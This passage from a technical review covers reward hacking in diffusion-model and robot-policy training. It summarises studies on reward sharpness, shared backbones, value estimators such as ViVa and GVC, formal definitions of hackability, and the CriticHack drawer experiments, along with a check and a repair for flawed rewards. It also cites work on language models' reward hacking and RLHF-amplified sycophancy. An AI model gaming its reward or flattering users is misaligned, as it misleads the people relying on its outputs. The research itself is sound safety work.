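I would treat the size of the improvement with caution. The main comparison reports that 86.7 per cent of CoRe's videos had motion and that the average of six quality measures rose from 81.4 to 84.1. But the paper's appendix lists two runs with this objective, in which 81.9 and 84.7 per cent of videos had motion. Averaging the six measures for those runs gives 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the original generator. The tests of each objective also ran for only 100 generator updates after a shared start, whereas the earlier run took several hundred to collapse. Su and colleagues did not test a frozen head with the moving target,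 so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from retraining the head and how much from stopping the push in time.

### Sharp reward gradients

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image make a classifier give the wrong answer. They suggest that a reward model is least reliable where its rating changes steeply, and measure this with

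sharpness = E[ r(x) − min r(x + δ) ]

where the minimum is over all small changes δ up to a size ρ. For small ρ this is about ρ times the length of the reward's gradient. With ρ = 0.01, a gradient of length 2 gives a sharpness of 0.02, and one of length 50 gives 0.5. In the second case, a change that nobody would notice can raise the reward a great deal, and a method that follows the gradient will find it.

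Kim and Sim tracked sharpness while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, another preference model. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because sharpness could rise and quality fall during training for separate reasons.

Kim and Sim's method gives better evidence. Before each update, they shift the image and the generator's parameters slightly in the directions that lower the reward most, then compute the gradient at that point. An improvement that depends on one precise pattern of pixels should disappear under such a shift. Adding this step to AlignProp, an existing training method, raised the score on HPSv2.1, the reward used in training, from 24.9 to 32.0. It also raised the score on PickScore, which was not used in training, from 20.2 to 21.5. Since the training reward rose too, the method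 does more than restrain the generator. Seventeen human raters also preferred its images in most comparisons, though Kim and Sim consider that study too small to be conclusive.

The experiments covered only pixel-based rewards. Steep gradients may be an even bigger problem for latent rewards, because the generator can adjust each latent value directly. A robot has less freedom than the generator, since it can only produce images that its body and surroundings allow.

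### Does a shared backbone make hacking easier?

Su and colleagues argue that latent rewards are especially easy to exploit because small changes to any latent value can affect the rating, there is no decoder between the generator's output and the reward model, and the gradient passes through only one denoising step. Their generator and reward model also share the backbone's parameters, so freezing the reward model freezes only its head, and each generator update changes the features that the head uses. In principle, these changes could raise the reward even if the video stays the same.

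The results in the table above suggest that this was not the main problem, at least in that run. The average rating of the dataset videos fell slightly, from 0.551 to 0.540, whereas it should have risen if the features had changed in a way that inflated all ratings. The unrestrained run may have been different, but Su and colleagues do not report these ratings for it.

How well the head works on a given layer seems to affect how long the generator keeps producing videos with motion. A head on block 8 agreed with human preferences 76.4 per cent of the time, and the generator trained for 850 updates before the share of its videos with motion fell below 30 per cent. With a head on block 16, agreement was 71.6 per cent, and the share fell below 30 per cent after 290 updates. The backbone was shared in both cases.

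Evidence from the other studies is mixed. Mi and colleagues used a separate copy of the backbone for the reward, and motion increased instead of disappearing, but their generator was ten times larger and their labels were specifically about motion. DiNa-LRM was also separate from the generator, and hacking appeared only late in training. Yet the generator also exploited the pixel-based rewards that Hong and colleagues tested, which share nothing with it. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* uses a shared backbone as part of its defence against hacking, because sharing allows training on several rewards at once with little extra computation.

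Reward hacking can therefore occur without a shared backbone, but whether sharing speeds it up is still unknown. Finding out would require training the same generator three times on the same preference data, each time with a different reward model: one that shares the generator's backbone, one that uses a frozen copy of it, and one that scores decoded pixels. The test would then compare how quickly quality falls as the reward rises.

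## Diffusion and video models as value estimators

The reward models in the previous section rate a picture or video as it stands. A value estimator has to predict what will happen next, which depends on the policy, as in the earlier example of the fallen bowl. Suppose that success is worth 1, that there is no discounting, and that a robot has just dropped the box it was packing:

- If its policy recovers and finishes the task 90 per cent of the time, the value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.
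- If its policy never recovers, the value is 0.

The camera image is the same in both cases, so a model can learn the right value only from data on what a particular policy does from that point on.

There are two common ways to train such a model. Monte Carlo training trains the model to predict the return that followed each recorded state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains it to predict the next reward plus γ times its own estimate for the next state. A network that estimates values to help train a policy is called a critic. Many critics estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

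### ViVa: a video generator with a value as output

In *ViVa*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) turn the video generator Wan2.2 into a value model. They argue that vision-language models learn mainly from still images, whereas video generators learn how scenes change. Their value model belongs to Liang and colleagues' temporal value family.

ViVa takes images from three cameras and the robot's proprioception, meaning readings of its own state such as joint positions. It predicts the proprioception 50 steps later, together with the value of the current state. Wan2.2 works on a sequence of compressed frames, so everything has to take that form:

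1. An encoder compresses each camera image into one frame.
2. The current proprioception fills another frame, with its numbers repeated as often as necessary.
3. Two further frames hold the future proprioception and the value. Every element of the value frame is the same number.
4. During training, noise covers only these last two frames, and the model learns to remove it by flow matching.
5. In use, the model generates both frames from noise, and the average of the value frame is the estimate.

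ViVa uses only one denoising step. The best prediction from pure noise in a single step is the average of the possible answers, so ViVa in effect does ordinary regression, starting from a video generator's weights. Its input also shows only a single moment, like a still image. Any advantage over a vision-language model therefore has to come from the pretraining or from predicting the robot's future state.

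The training targets are Monte Carlo returns. In an episode of T steps, the target at step t is

G_t = (T − t) / T after a success, and (T − t) / T + 1 after a failure.

At step 240 of 300, the target is 0.2 if the episode succeeds and 1.2 if it fails. For episodes of similar length, the ideal estimate is the remaining share of the episode plus the probability of failure, so a 20 per cent risk of failure counts as much as a fifth of the episode. Lower values are better under this formula, yet the paper's tests count a rise in value as an improvement. The method as published also scales the output to between 0 and 1, although the targets go up to nearly 2. Anyone reimplementing it would have to decide on both the sign and the scale.

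### From values to a better policy

Lv and colleagues use ViVa inside RECAP, a training method that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, developed for real robots. RECAP uses the value model to estimate the advantage of each recorded action, which is how much better things went than expected over the next N steps:

A = r_k + … + r_{k+N−1} + V(s_{k+N}) − V(s_k)

In RECAP, every step has a small negative reward, and values run from −1 to 0. If the rewards over 50 steps add up to −0.05 and the value rises from −0.40 to −0.30, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.05. Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold are labelled "positive". The policy then trains on all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. When the policy runs on the robot, the label is set to "positive".

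Lv and colleagues tested this on three tasks with real robots: folding a shirt, packing a box, and tidying a paper roll by tearing off a sheet and sealing the end with a sticker. They compared ViVa with a vision-language value model that follows Amin and colleagues' design, and with two policies trained only by imitation. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Method | Shirt | Box | Paper roll | Average |
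|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, π0.5 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 46.7 |
| Imitation, Gigabrain-0 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 40.0 |
| RECAP with vision-language values | 70 | 60 | 60 | 63.3 |
| RECAP with ViVa | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80.0 |

Every task's success rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests ten attempts per task. If so, ViVa's lead over the vision-language model is 24 successes to 19, out of 30 attempts each, and chance could explain that gap.

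### Do ViVa's values respond to mistakes?

Lv and colleagues also checked the values directly on 50 held-out episodes per task. They first measured how well the values correlated with progress over an episode. ViVa had the higher correlation on shirts (0.98 against 0.74 for the vision-language model) and paper rolls (0.95 against 0.93), but the lower one on boxes (0.87 against 0.95).

A value can follow overall progress and still miss every mistake, so they also marked milestones and errors by hand. A value model detects a milestone if its average output rises around that moment, and an error if it falls. These are the detection rates in per cent:

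| Task | Milestones, vision-language | Milestones, ViVa | Errors, vision-language | Errors, ViVa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 40.7 | 99.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Box | 76.5 | 73.3 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| Paper roll | 70.4 | 76.2 | 66.7 | 77.8 |

ViVa missed nearly four in ten errors on the box task. Its perfect result on shirts may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the shirt test seems to have contained few errors. Every error-detection rate that Lv and colleagues report for shirts, across all versions of the model, is 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

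Without the pretrained video weights, milestone detection fell from 73.3 to 52.3 per cent on boxes and from 76.2 to 48.9 per cent on paper rolls, so the pretraining seems to help. Predicting the robot's future state improved error detection on both tasks, but the simplest version, which took only images as input and predicted only the value, detected the most milestones on boxes. Predicting future images as well made the values less accurate. On trousers, which were absent from training, ViVa detected 64.3 per cent of milestones, compared with 39.7 per cent for the vision-language model, but Lv and colleagues did not test error detection on trousers.

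These checks show whether a value moves in the right direction, but not whether states with a predicted 20 per cent risk of failure lead to failure one time in five.

### Critics that reach a value in several steps

An ordinary critic computes a value in one pass through a network. Agrawalla, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *floq*, instead start from a random number z and move it towards the value in several steps, usually eight. If y is the TD target and t runs from 0 to 1, the network v_θ trains on

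loss = (v_θ((1 − t)z + ty, t, s, a) − (y − z))²

Floq applies flow matching to a single number, the critic's value estimate. Agrawalla and colleagues tested it on OGBench, a set of simulated control tasks with fixed datasets of recorded behaviour. On the hardest groups of tasks, floq succeeded 34 per cent of the time with its default settings and 38 per cent with tuned ones, compared with 21 per cent for the same method with an ordinary critic. On a sample of tasks, averaging eight ordinary critics, which takes as much computation as floq, still produced worse results.

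In *Value Flows*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use flow matching to model the whole distribution of returns. If a state leads equally often to returns of 0 and 1, their critic should output values near 0 for some z and near 1 for others, whereas floq is trained to output 0.5 for every z. They report success rates that are, on average, 1.3 times those of earlier methods.

Flow-based critics may help for reasons other than the extra information about the distribution of returns. In *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?*, Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar (2026) kept floq's network and changed only its target. On four tasks, training it to predict the average return gave success rates of 52, 86, 72 and 94 per cent, while training it to model the distribution gave 30, 74, 72 and 94. They attribute floq's advantage to training at every intermediate step, which lets later steps correct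 earlier errors and lets the network adapt to changing targets without relearning its internal features. When they added random noise to the targets, floq's performance fell more slowly than an ordinary critic's. A more direct test had mixed results. When an outdated copy of the network ran the first quarter of the steps, success rose slightly on two tasks but fell from 98 to 43 per cent on a third.

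Dong and colleagues made the most direct check of value estimates in this group. On one task, they compared a histogram of predicted returns with the returns of 5,000 recorded trajectories. By a standard measure of distance between distributions, their critic's predictions were a third as far from the recorded returns as those of the best alternative. However, another agent had produced the trajectories, so the recorded returns came from a different policy than the one the critic was estimating. The two distributions can also match when the critic assigns high returns to the wrong states.

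### The Generative Value Classifier

Swerdlow, Dong and Finn (2026), in *Generative Value Classifier*, get a value from a generative model of actions. Their critic, GVC, is in effect a policy that takes the return as an extra input. It estimates how likely an action is in state s, given that the return turns out to be z. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of each return:

p(z | s, a) ∝ p(a | s, z) · p(z | s)

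Q(s, a) is the average of z under these probabilities. The second factor, the return prior, comes from a separate network whose only input is the state.

For example, suppose the return is either 1 or 0, and that 30 per cent of attempts from this state succeed. If the action has a likelihood of 0.6 among successful attempts and 0.1 among failed ones, weighting each likelihood by its share of attempts gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for success and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for failure. The value is the success term divided by the sum of the two, 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72. Doubling both likelihoods would leave the value unchanged, so an action doesn't get a higher value just because it is common. The relative reward of Nuti and colleagues has the same advantage over plain likelihood.

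A flow-matching model does not give p(a | s, z) directly, so GVC uses the model's prediction error instead. It adds noise to the action and measures how well the network predicts the direction from the noise to the action when given each possible return. GVC treats a smaller error as a higher likelihood. Because the error is a rough substitute for the likelihood, Swerdlow and colleagues multiply it by a tuned factor, usually 40, and give the logarithm of the prior a weight of 0.1. GVC therefore follows Bayes's rule only loosely.

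The training data are single transitions from a fixed dataset or from the agent's own practice. For each one, GVC takes its predicted distribution of returns at the next step, discounts it and adds the reward. This gives a target distribution, which trains the critic in three ways:

- The action model learns to reproduce the recorded action under each return, in proportion to that return's target probability.
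- The return prior learns to predict the target distribution from the state.
- A squared error pulls Q(s, a) towards the target's average. Swerdlow and colleagues call this value anchoring.

A separate flow-matching policy learns to imitate the recorded actions. At each decision it generates four or eight candidates, GVC estimates their values, and the agent executes the one with the highest estimate.

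The closest comparison is BFN, which selects actions in the same way but has an ordinary critic. These are average success rates in per cent after training on fixed OGBench datasets:

| Tasks | BFN | Value Flows | GVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene, sparse reward | 86 | 94 | 98 |
| 3×3 puzzle, sparse reward | 97 | 21 | 98 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 32 | 27 | 41 |
| 4×5 puzzle | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| 4×6 puzzle | 5 | 4 | 10 |
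| Two cubes | 66 | 69 | 65 |
| Three cubes | 6 | 14 | 10 |

GVC's gains over BFN are modest on most of these tasks. On six tasks where the agents then trained in the environment, GVC's average rose from 67 to 99 per cent and BFN's from 45 to 89, so the extra training narrowed GVC's lead from about 22 percentage points to 10. On Tool Hang, a long simulated assembly task, GVC reached about 85 per cent within 500,000 steps, while QC, which uses the same training method with an ordinary critic, reached about 50 per cent after a million.

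Much of this gain comes from modelling the actions. Without this training, success on Tool Hang fell to about 50 per cent. When the action model trained on every action equally, whatever the return, success was about 70 per cent, so roughly half the benefit came simply from learning to generate actions. But the generative part could not produce useful values by itself, and without value anchoring, success stayed below 10 per cent on all three tasks tested. An update also takes five to nine times as long as with a critic that outputs a single number.

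Swerdlow and colleagues evaluate the critic by task success and ablations, without comparing its values with actual returns. Their results show that GVC ranks candidate actions well enough to choose between them, but its values could still be wrong.

### Values learned from another policy's data

A Monte Carlo value describes whatever policy produced the data, as Amin and colleagues acknowledge about RECAP. Its value model learns first from human demonstrations, and later from a mixture of demonstrations and robot attempts. If people recover from a dropped box 90 per cent of the time and the robot 30 per cent, an equal mixture gives a value of 0.6, which is too low for people and too high for the robot. The robot may then learn to take risks from which only a person would recover. Amin and colleagues concede that the method is less optimal than estimating the new policy's own values, but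 they found it simple and very reliable. Apart from reporting task success, they illustrate the values with plots of example episodes, in which the estimate falls at visible mistakes.

The choice of episodes can also distort values. For ViVa's first round, Lv and colleagues collected 150 successful and 50 failed episodes for every task, so 25 per cent were failures. The starting policy failed 80 per cent of the time on paper rolls and 50 per cent on shirts. Unless human corrections turned many failing attempts into successes, failure was much rarer in the data than in practice. This matters less for ranking actions than for estimating risk, but an action that often leads to failure could still look acceptable.

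### Actions that look better than they are

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours overestimates. Suppose eight candidates all have a true value of 0.5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the eight estimates will average about 0.64. In TD learning, this estimate becomes part of the target for the previous step, so the error can spread to earlier steps. Monte Carlo targets avoid this because they use observed returns.

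GVC limits the problem by clipping its targets to the range of possible returns, and by choosing the next action with one copy of the critic but taking the value from a copy that updates more slowly. On Tool Hang and the other tasks from the same benchmark, it also trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. The candidates should stay close to the data, since they come from a policy that imitates recorded actions.

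Swerdlow and colleagues removed this last restriction by training a policy to follow the gradient of GVC's value, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. On Tool Hang, its success rate stayed near zero at every penalty they tried, while choosing among candidates reached 91 per cent. On the 4×4 puzzle, it peaked at about 30 per cent and then declined. They suggest that following the gradient can take the policy outside the data and make training unstable. This is consistent with the policy moving towards actions whose value is overestimated, but they report only success rates, so it is unclear whether the predicted values rose as performance fell.

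*Cosmos Policy* (2026) also chooses among proposed actions, using a video model fine-tuned to predict the future state and its value. An error in either prediction can make a bad action look good. To combine several value predictions, the method checks whether most of them indicate success or failure, then averages only that majority. With predictions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, the result is 0.15, while the mean of all three is 0.4. This excludes a single overly optimistic prediction, but doesn't correct an error that most of the predictions share.

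RECAP restricts the policy more tightly because the policy learns only from actions that a robot or a person has already taken. An overestimate can give a bad action a positive label, but the policy cannot search for new actions that the value model overrates. If the policy repeats the bad action in the next round, the recorded returns will include the consequences.

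## Why optimisation exploits errors in a learned reward

Choosing the highest-rated of eight actions tends to select one whose rating is too high, and training a policy on a learned reward similarly favours whole patterns of behaviour that the reward overrates. If the reward overrates some kind of failure, training can make that failure more common along with success. Theorems describe how closely a learned reward must match the true one before it is safe to maximise, and a fairly simple formula predicts which behaviours will become more common. Both apply to fixed rewards from any source, including diffusion models, although the most careful experiments so far used vision-language models as rewards.

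### When two rewards rank policies differently

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J_1(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J_2(π) its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

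J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′)

The learned and true rewards are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the learned return can never lower the true one.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns 1 while cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth 2 to the owner, earns 0. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, provided that the robot either always cleans any given room or never does.

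That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. It is worth 1.5 to the owner but earns a reward of only 0.5. Another policy cleans only the attic, which is worth 1 and earns 1, so training on the reward would favour this policy even though it is worth less to the owner.

This happens in general because expected return is linear in how often the policy visits each situation:

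J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F_π(s, a)

A policy's return under a reward function depends on how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Each reward function has a direction in which shifting these visits raises its return fastest. Unless two reward functions share that direction, some shift raises one return and lowers the other. The pair is called unhackable over a set of policies if no change from one policy in the set to another has this effect. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes all stochastic policies, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank every policy in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Restricting the set to policies that already earn a high return does not help, because it still leaves room for small changes in every direction.

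A video model's likelihood will almost never rank all policies exactly as the task does, so almost every frozen reward described so far is hackable in this sense. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. VIPER's reward also depends on earlier frames, but those frames can count as part of the state.

A tiny reversal between two policies that training never reaches is enough to make a pair of reward functions hackable, so, as Skalse and colleagues write, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their condition too restrictive and argues that a definition needs a threshold for the true reward. Under the resulting definition, stated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the learned reward must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, and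 hacking occurs if the best policy under the learned reward earns less true reward than the reference policy.

Accuracy does not rule out hacking either. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *CRITICHACK*, citing Fluri and colleagues, that low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimisation. Regret is how much less true return a policy gets than the best available policy. For example, a reward that is correct in 999 recorded situations and too high by 10 in one more has an average error of 0.01, but a policy can learn to seek out that one situation and stay there.

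### The same problem in a learned simulator

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the argument from rewards to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if one policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in the real environment. The paper proves that, on any set of policies with room for small changes, every imperfect simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies do equally well in it.

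For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable reward always exists alongside the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this result slightly by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a second reward that distinguishes them can only agree with the first or reverse it. Simulators have no matching guarantee, even with this correction and with other degenerate cases excluded.

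The paper does find a limit within which a simulator is safe. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the designer will accept reversals in which at least one of the two differences in return is no larger than ε. Let δ be the largest error in the probability that the simulator gives to any event at the next step. The simulator is then safe if the effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), is at most

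H = [(1 + ε) + sqrt((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, and δ would have to fall to about 0.0001 for that horizon to be safe. A rougher, more conservative estimate of the safe horizon is sqrt(ε/δ).

These results are about the simulator, not the reward, but a single agent can face both problems. For example, the GenReward agents that used DreamerV3 trained inside a learned model of the environment on a reward that was also partly learned.

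Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose a broader explanation, mainly for language models. They argue that a reward compresses a complicated objective into a single number, so very different behaviours can get the same score. Optimisation then favours whichever is easiest to produce. If the policy and the reward model train together, they may develop the same blind spots. This is a reason for caution about methods like DIFO and CoRe, even though retraining helped in both.

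Their survey sorts exploits by what the policy takes advantage of, from surface features such as high-contrast image artefacts to the sensors. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that fooled the reward model by placing itself between the camera and an object. Any reward computed from a camera image could have this weakness. But compression alone does not predict which failure will grow in a particular case.

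### How training reweights behaviour

A common way to limit reward hacking is to penalise the policy for moving away from where it started. Let p(x) be the probability of an execution x under the original policy, q(x) its probability under the new one, and r(x) its total reward. Training maximises

E_q[r(x)] − b · KL(q ‖ p)

where b sets the strength of the penalty. Writing r(x) as b ln exp(r(x)/b) puts everything under one logarithm:

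−b · E_q[ ln( q(x) / (p(x) exp(r(x)/b)) ) ]

Now define a new distribution, with Z chosen so that its probabilities sum to 1:

q*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z

The objective becomes

b ln Z − b · KL(q ‖ q*)

Z does not depend on q, and the divergence has its minimum, zero, when q equals q*. The best new probability is therefore the old probability multiplied by exp(r/b) and rescaled. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out these steps for whole trajectories, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier.

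In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret p as a prior belief and exp(r/b) as evidence. They point out that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward is perfect.

Here is an invented example. A robot succeeds 17 per cent of the time, acts on the wrong object 14 per cent of the time and fails in some other way 69 per cent of the time. The reward model gives these outcomes 0.70, 0.65 and 0.20. With b = 0.5, the weights are

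- success: 0.17 × exp(1.4) = 0.69
- wrong object: 0.14 × exp(1.3) = 0.51
- other failure: 0.69 × exp(0.4) = 1.03

Dividing each by their sum gives 31, 23 and 46 per cent. The reward model correctly scores success above wrong-object failures, but both grow at the expense of the other failures, which score far lower.

What happens under stronger optimisation depends on which of the two scores higher. The last two columns of this table swap their rewards (all figures are percentages of executions):

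| b | Success (reward 0.70) | Wrong object (0.65) | Success (0.65) | Wrong object (0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17 | 14 | 17 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 65 | 33 | 42 | 57 |
| 0.02 | 94 | 6 | 9 | 91 |

In the last two columns, success more than doubles before it collapses. Someone who stopped at b = 0.1 would see a much improved policy, even though most of its executions now acted on the wrong object.

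When the penalty is strong enough that the policy changes little, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives this for language models that flatter their users. The change in a behaviour's frequency is roughly its covariance with the reward, divided by b. In the example, the overall average is 0.348, so wrong-object failures should grow by 0.14 × (0.65 − 0.348) / 0.5, or 8.5 percentage points, compared with an exact figure of 9.0.

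The same paper shows that picking the best of N samples has a similar effect. With N = 8, the highest-scoring kind of sample becomes eight times as likely, and a median-scoring one becomes a sixteenth as likely. The same applies to GVC, the critic that picks among four or eight candidate actions.

The formula assumes that training can change the probability of any execution independently of the rest. A real policy controls only its own actions, so it can't make a lucky bounce more likely. Training may also be unable to remove one behaviour without removing another.

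### CriticHack: opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues tested the formula on robot policies in a study called CriticHack. The diffusion model here is the policy, which generates short sequences of arm movements. Two frozen vision-language models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, provide the main rewards. Each scores eight frames of an execution against a written instruction.

In the drawer task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer is already partly open. The researchers counted an execution as a wrong-object failure if the arm opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further and did not complete the task. They measured this from the simulator's state, which the reward models did not receive as input.

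The starting policy had learned only from demonstrations. It succeeded 17.2 per cent of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1 per cent of the time. Each training run then used 5,040 episodes, and the researchers tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions. The table gives the average changes in percentage points, over five runs for Robometer and true completion and three for the others:

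| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The increase of 1.6 points under true completion is small enough to be chance. Wrong-object failures increased in all five Robometer runs and in three more runs in an independent repetition. Since the task, the starting policy and the training method were the same in every row, the difference must come from the reward.

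The published recipe subtracts a penalty for every step, adds Robometer's estimate of progress, and stops once Robometer's confidence in success exceeds 60 per cent. In recordings from a related experiment, this threshold accepted 89 per cent of wrong-object failures but only 73 per cent of real successes. It accepted the failures at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for the successes, so the failures incurred fewer step penalties.

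Whether this is reward hacking depends on the definition. If success is all that matters, the Robometer policies improved on their starting point, so they pass the threshold test. If opening the wrong drawer does almost as much harm as a success does good, they got worse. Skalse and colleagues' definition applies either way, because the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Over all eight runs of each kind, training on Robometer produced the higher Robometer score, and training on true completion produced the higher success rate.

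Luo, Xu and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm, without any further training. Each row covers 120 trials and gives percentages:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Wrong-object failures differ by 14.2 points between the last two rows, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25. The size of the effect on hardware is therefore uncertain, but each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any policy trained on completion.

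### Why Robometer looked accurate

Researchers usually check whether a reward model separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's executions, but 0.539 when successes were compared only with failures involving the wrong object.

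The overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for the two kinds of failure:

A = λ A_wrong + (1 − λ) A_other

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, which is 72 of 424, or 0.17. The AUROC was 0.539 against these failures and 0.914 against the others, so the formula gives an overall AUROC of 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

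The ranking was worse in a second drawer study, which started from a policy already trained on learned rewards. Across every execution collected there, the AUROC was 0.813 overall but 0.372 against wrong-object failures, and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring executions opened the wrong drawer.

Robometer seems to recognise the action but not which drawer the instruction names. With the instruction "pick up the cup", almost every score fell to about 0.01. With "open the top drawer", executions that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one. Subtracting the score for the top drawer from the score for the middle drawer made things worse, with wrong-object failures usually outscoring successes.

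The rising success rate was misleading for a similar reason. In the second study, Robometer training turned 302 failures of other kinds into successes and 189 into wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. As in the worked example, the added successes and wrong-object failures mainly replaced low-scoring failures.

### Predicting the effect before training

A formula is more convincing if it predicts results than if it only explains them afterwards. In a second task, the simulated arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube beside it. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and choosing one position more often meant choosing the other less often, so it could not increase both kinds of stack at once.

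Robometer gave higher scores to stacks when the cube came from the second position. With the target in the first position and a nearly red decoy in the second, stacks of the decoy averaged 0.67 and stacks of the target 0.55. Luo, Xu and colleagues predicted before training that wrong-object stacks would become more common in this arrangement but not in two others. One of these swapped the two cubes, and the other kept the target in the first position but added a blue decoy in half of the episodes.

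Training on the learned reward raised wrong-object stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in the flagged arrangement, but cut them from 18 per cent to zero in both of the others. Training on true success eliminated them in the flagged arrangement too. Swapping two cubes could therefore change whether the same reward model produced a good policy or a bad one.

A more restricted experiment kept the diffusion policy frozen, so training changed only how often it used each of 24 fixed noise sequences. On the drawer task, the formula gives almost exactly the best answer to this problem. Across 26 combinations of task, reward and training run, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures and 0.79 with the changes in success. However, the predictions relied on the gain in reward measured during training to set b.

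This experiment also produced the collapse in the right-hand half of the earlier table. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. However, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the 20 training runs, and in none of the six drawer runs that used LIV, an older model that compares an image with a caption.

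### A check and a repair

The formula leads to a check that needs no training:

1. Run the starting policy a few hundred times.
2. Sort its executions into successes, wrong-object failures and failures of other kinds.
3. Have the reward model rate each of them.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the executions they compete with.

On the drawer task, they compete with all other executions, so the check compares them with the overall average. On the stacking task, it compares them with successful stacks. The check predicted the result correctly in all nine studies that trained the full diffusion policy, and Luo, Xu and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. It needs 120 to 512 labelled executions, few enough for a person to label from video if there is no simulator.

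The check has three weaknesses. Someone has to name the failure in advance and work out what it competes with. An average can also hide a few very high scores. If 95 per cent of the examples of a failure scored 0.2 and the rest scored 1.0, the average would be 0.24 and the failure would pass the check in the earlier example, but strong optimisation would still favour the few that scored 1.0. The check also covers only what the starting policy already does, and training can create new behaviour.

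If the check flags a reward, training more gently is not enough. In the second drawer study, wrong-object failures were already rising at the first checkpoint and grew as the policy moved further from its starting point. Luo, Xu and colleagues instead remove the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated execution, they restore the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, return every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, and render the frames again for Robometer to score. If the arm opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames show the arm beside a drawer that has not moved.

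On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The scores of successes barely changed. Training on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the flagged stacking arrangement, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and wrong-object stacks disappeared. On the real arm, the policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials.

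Two controls help explain why it works. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not solve the problem, so the improvement comes from the reset. Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre was far too strict, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes also nudged another drawer. Training on that rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

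The repair requires a simulator during training and knowledge of which objects the instruction names. It also means the reward doesn't reflect side effects. A robot that opens both drawers receives the full reward, because the re-rendered frames show the upper one back in place.

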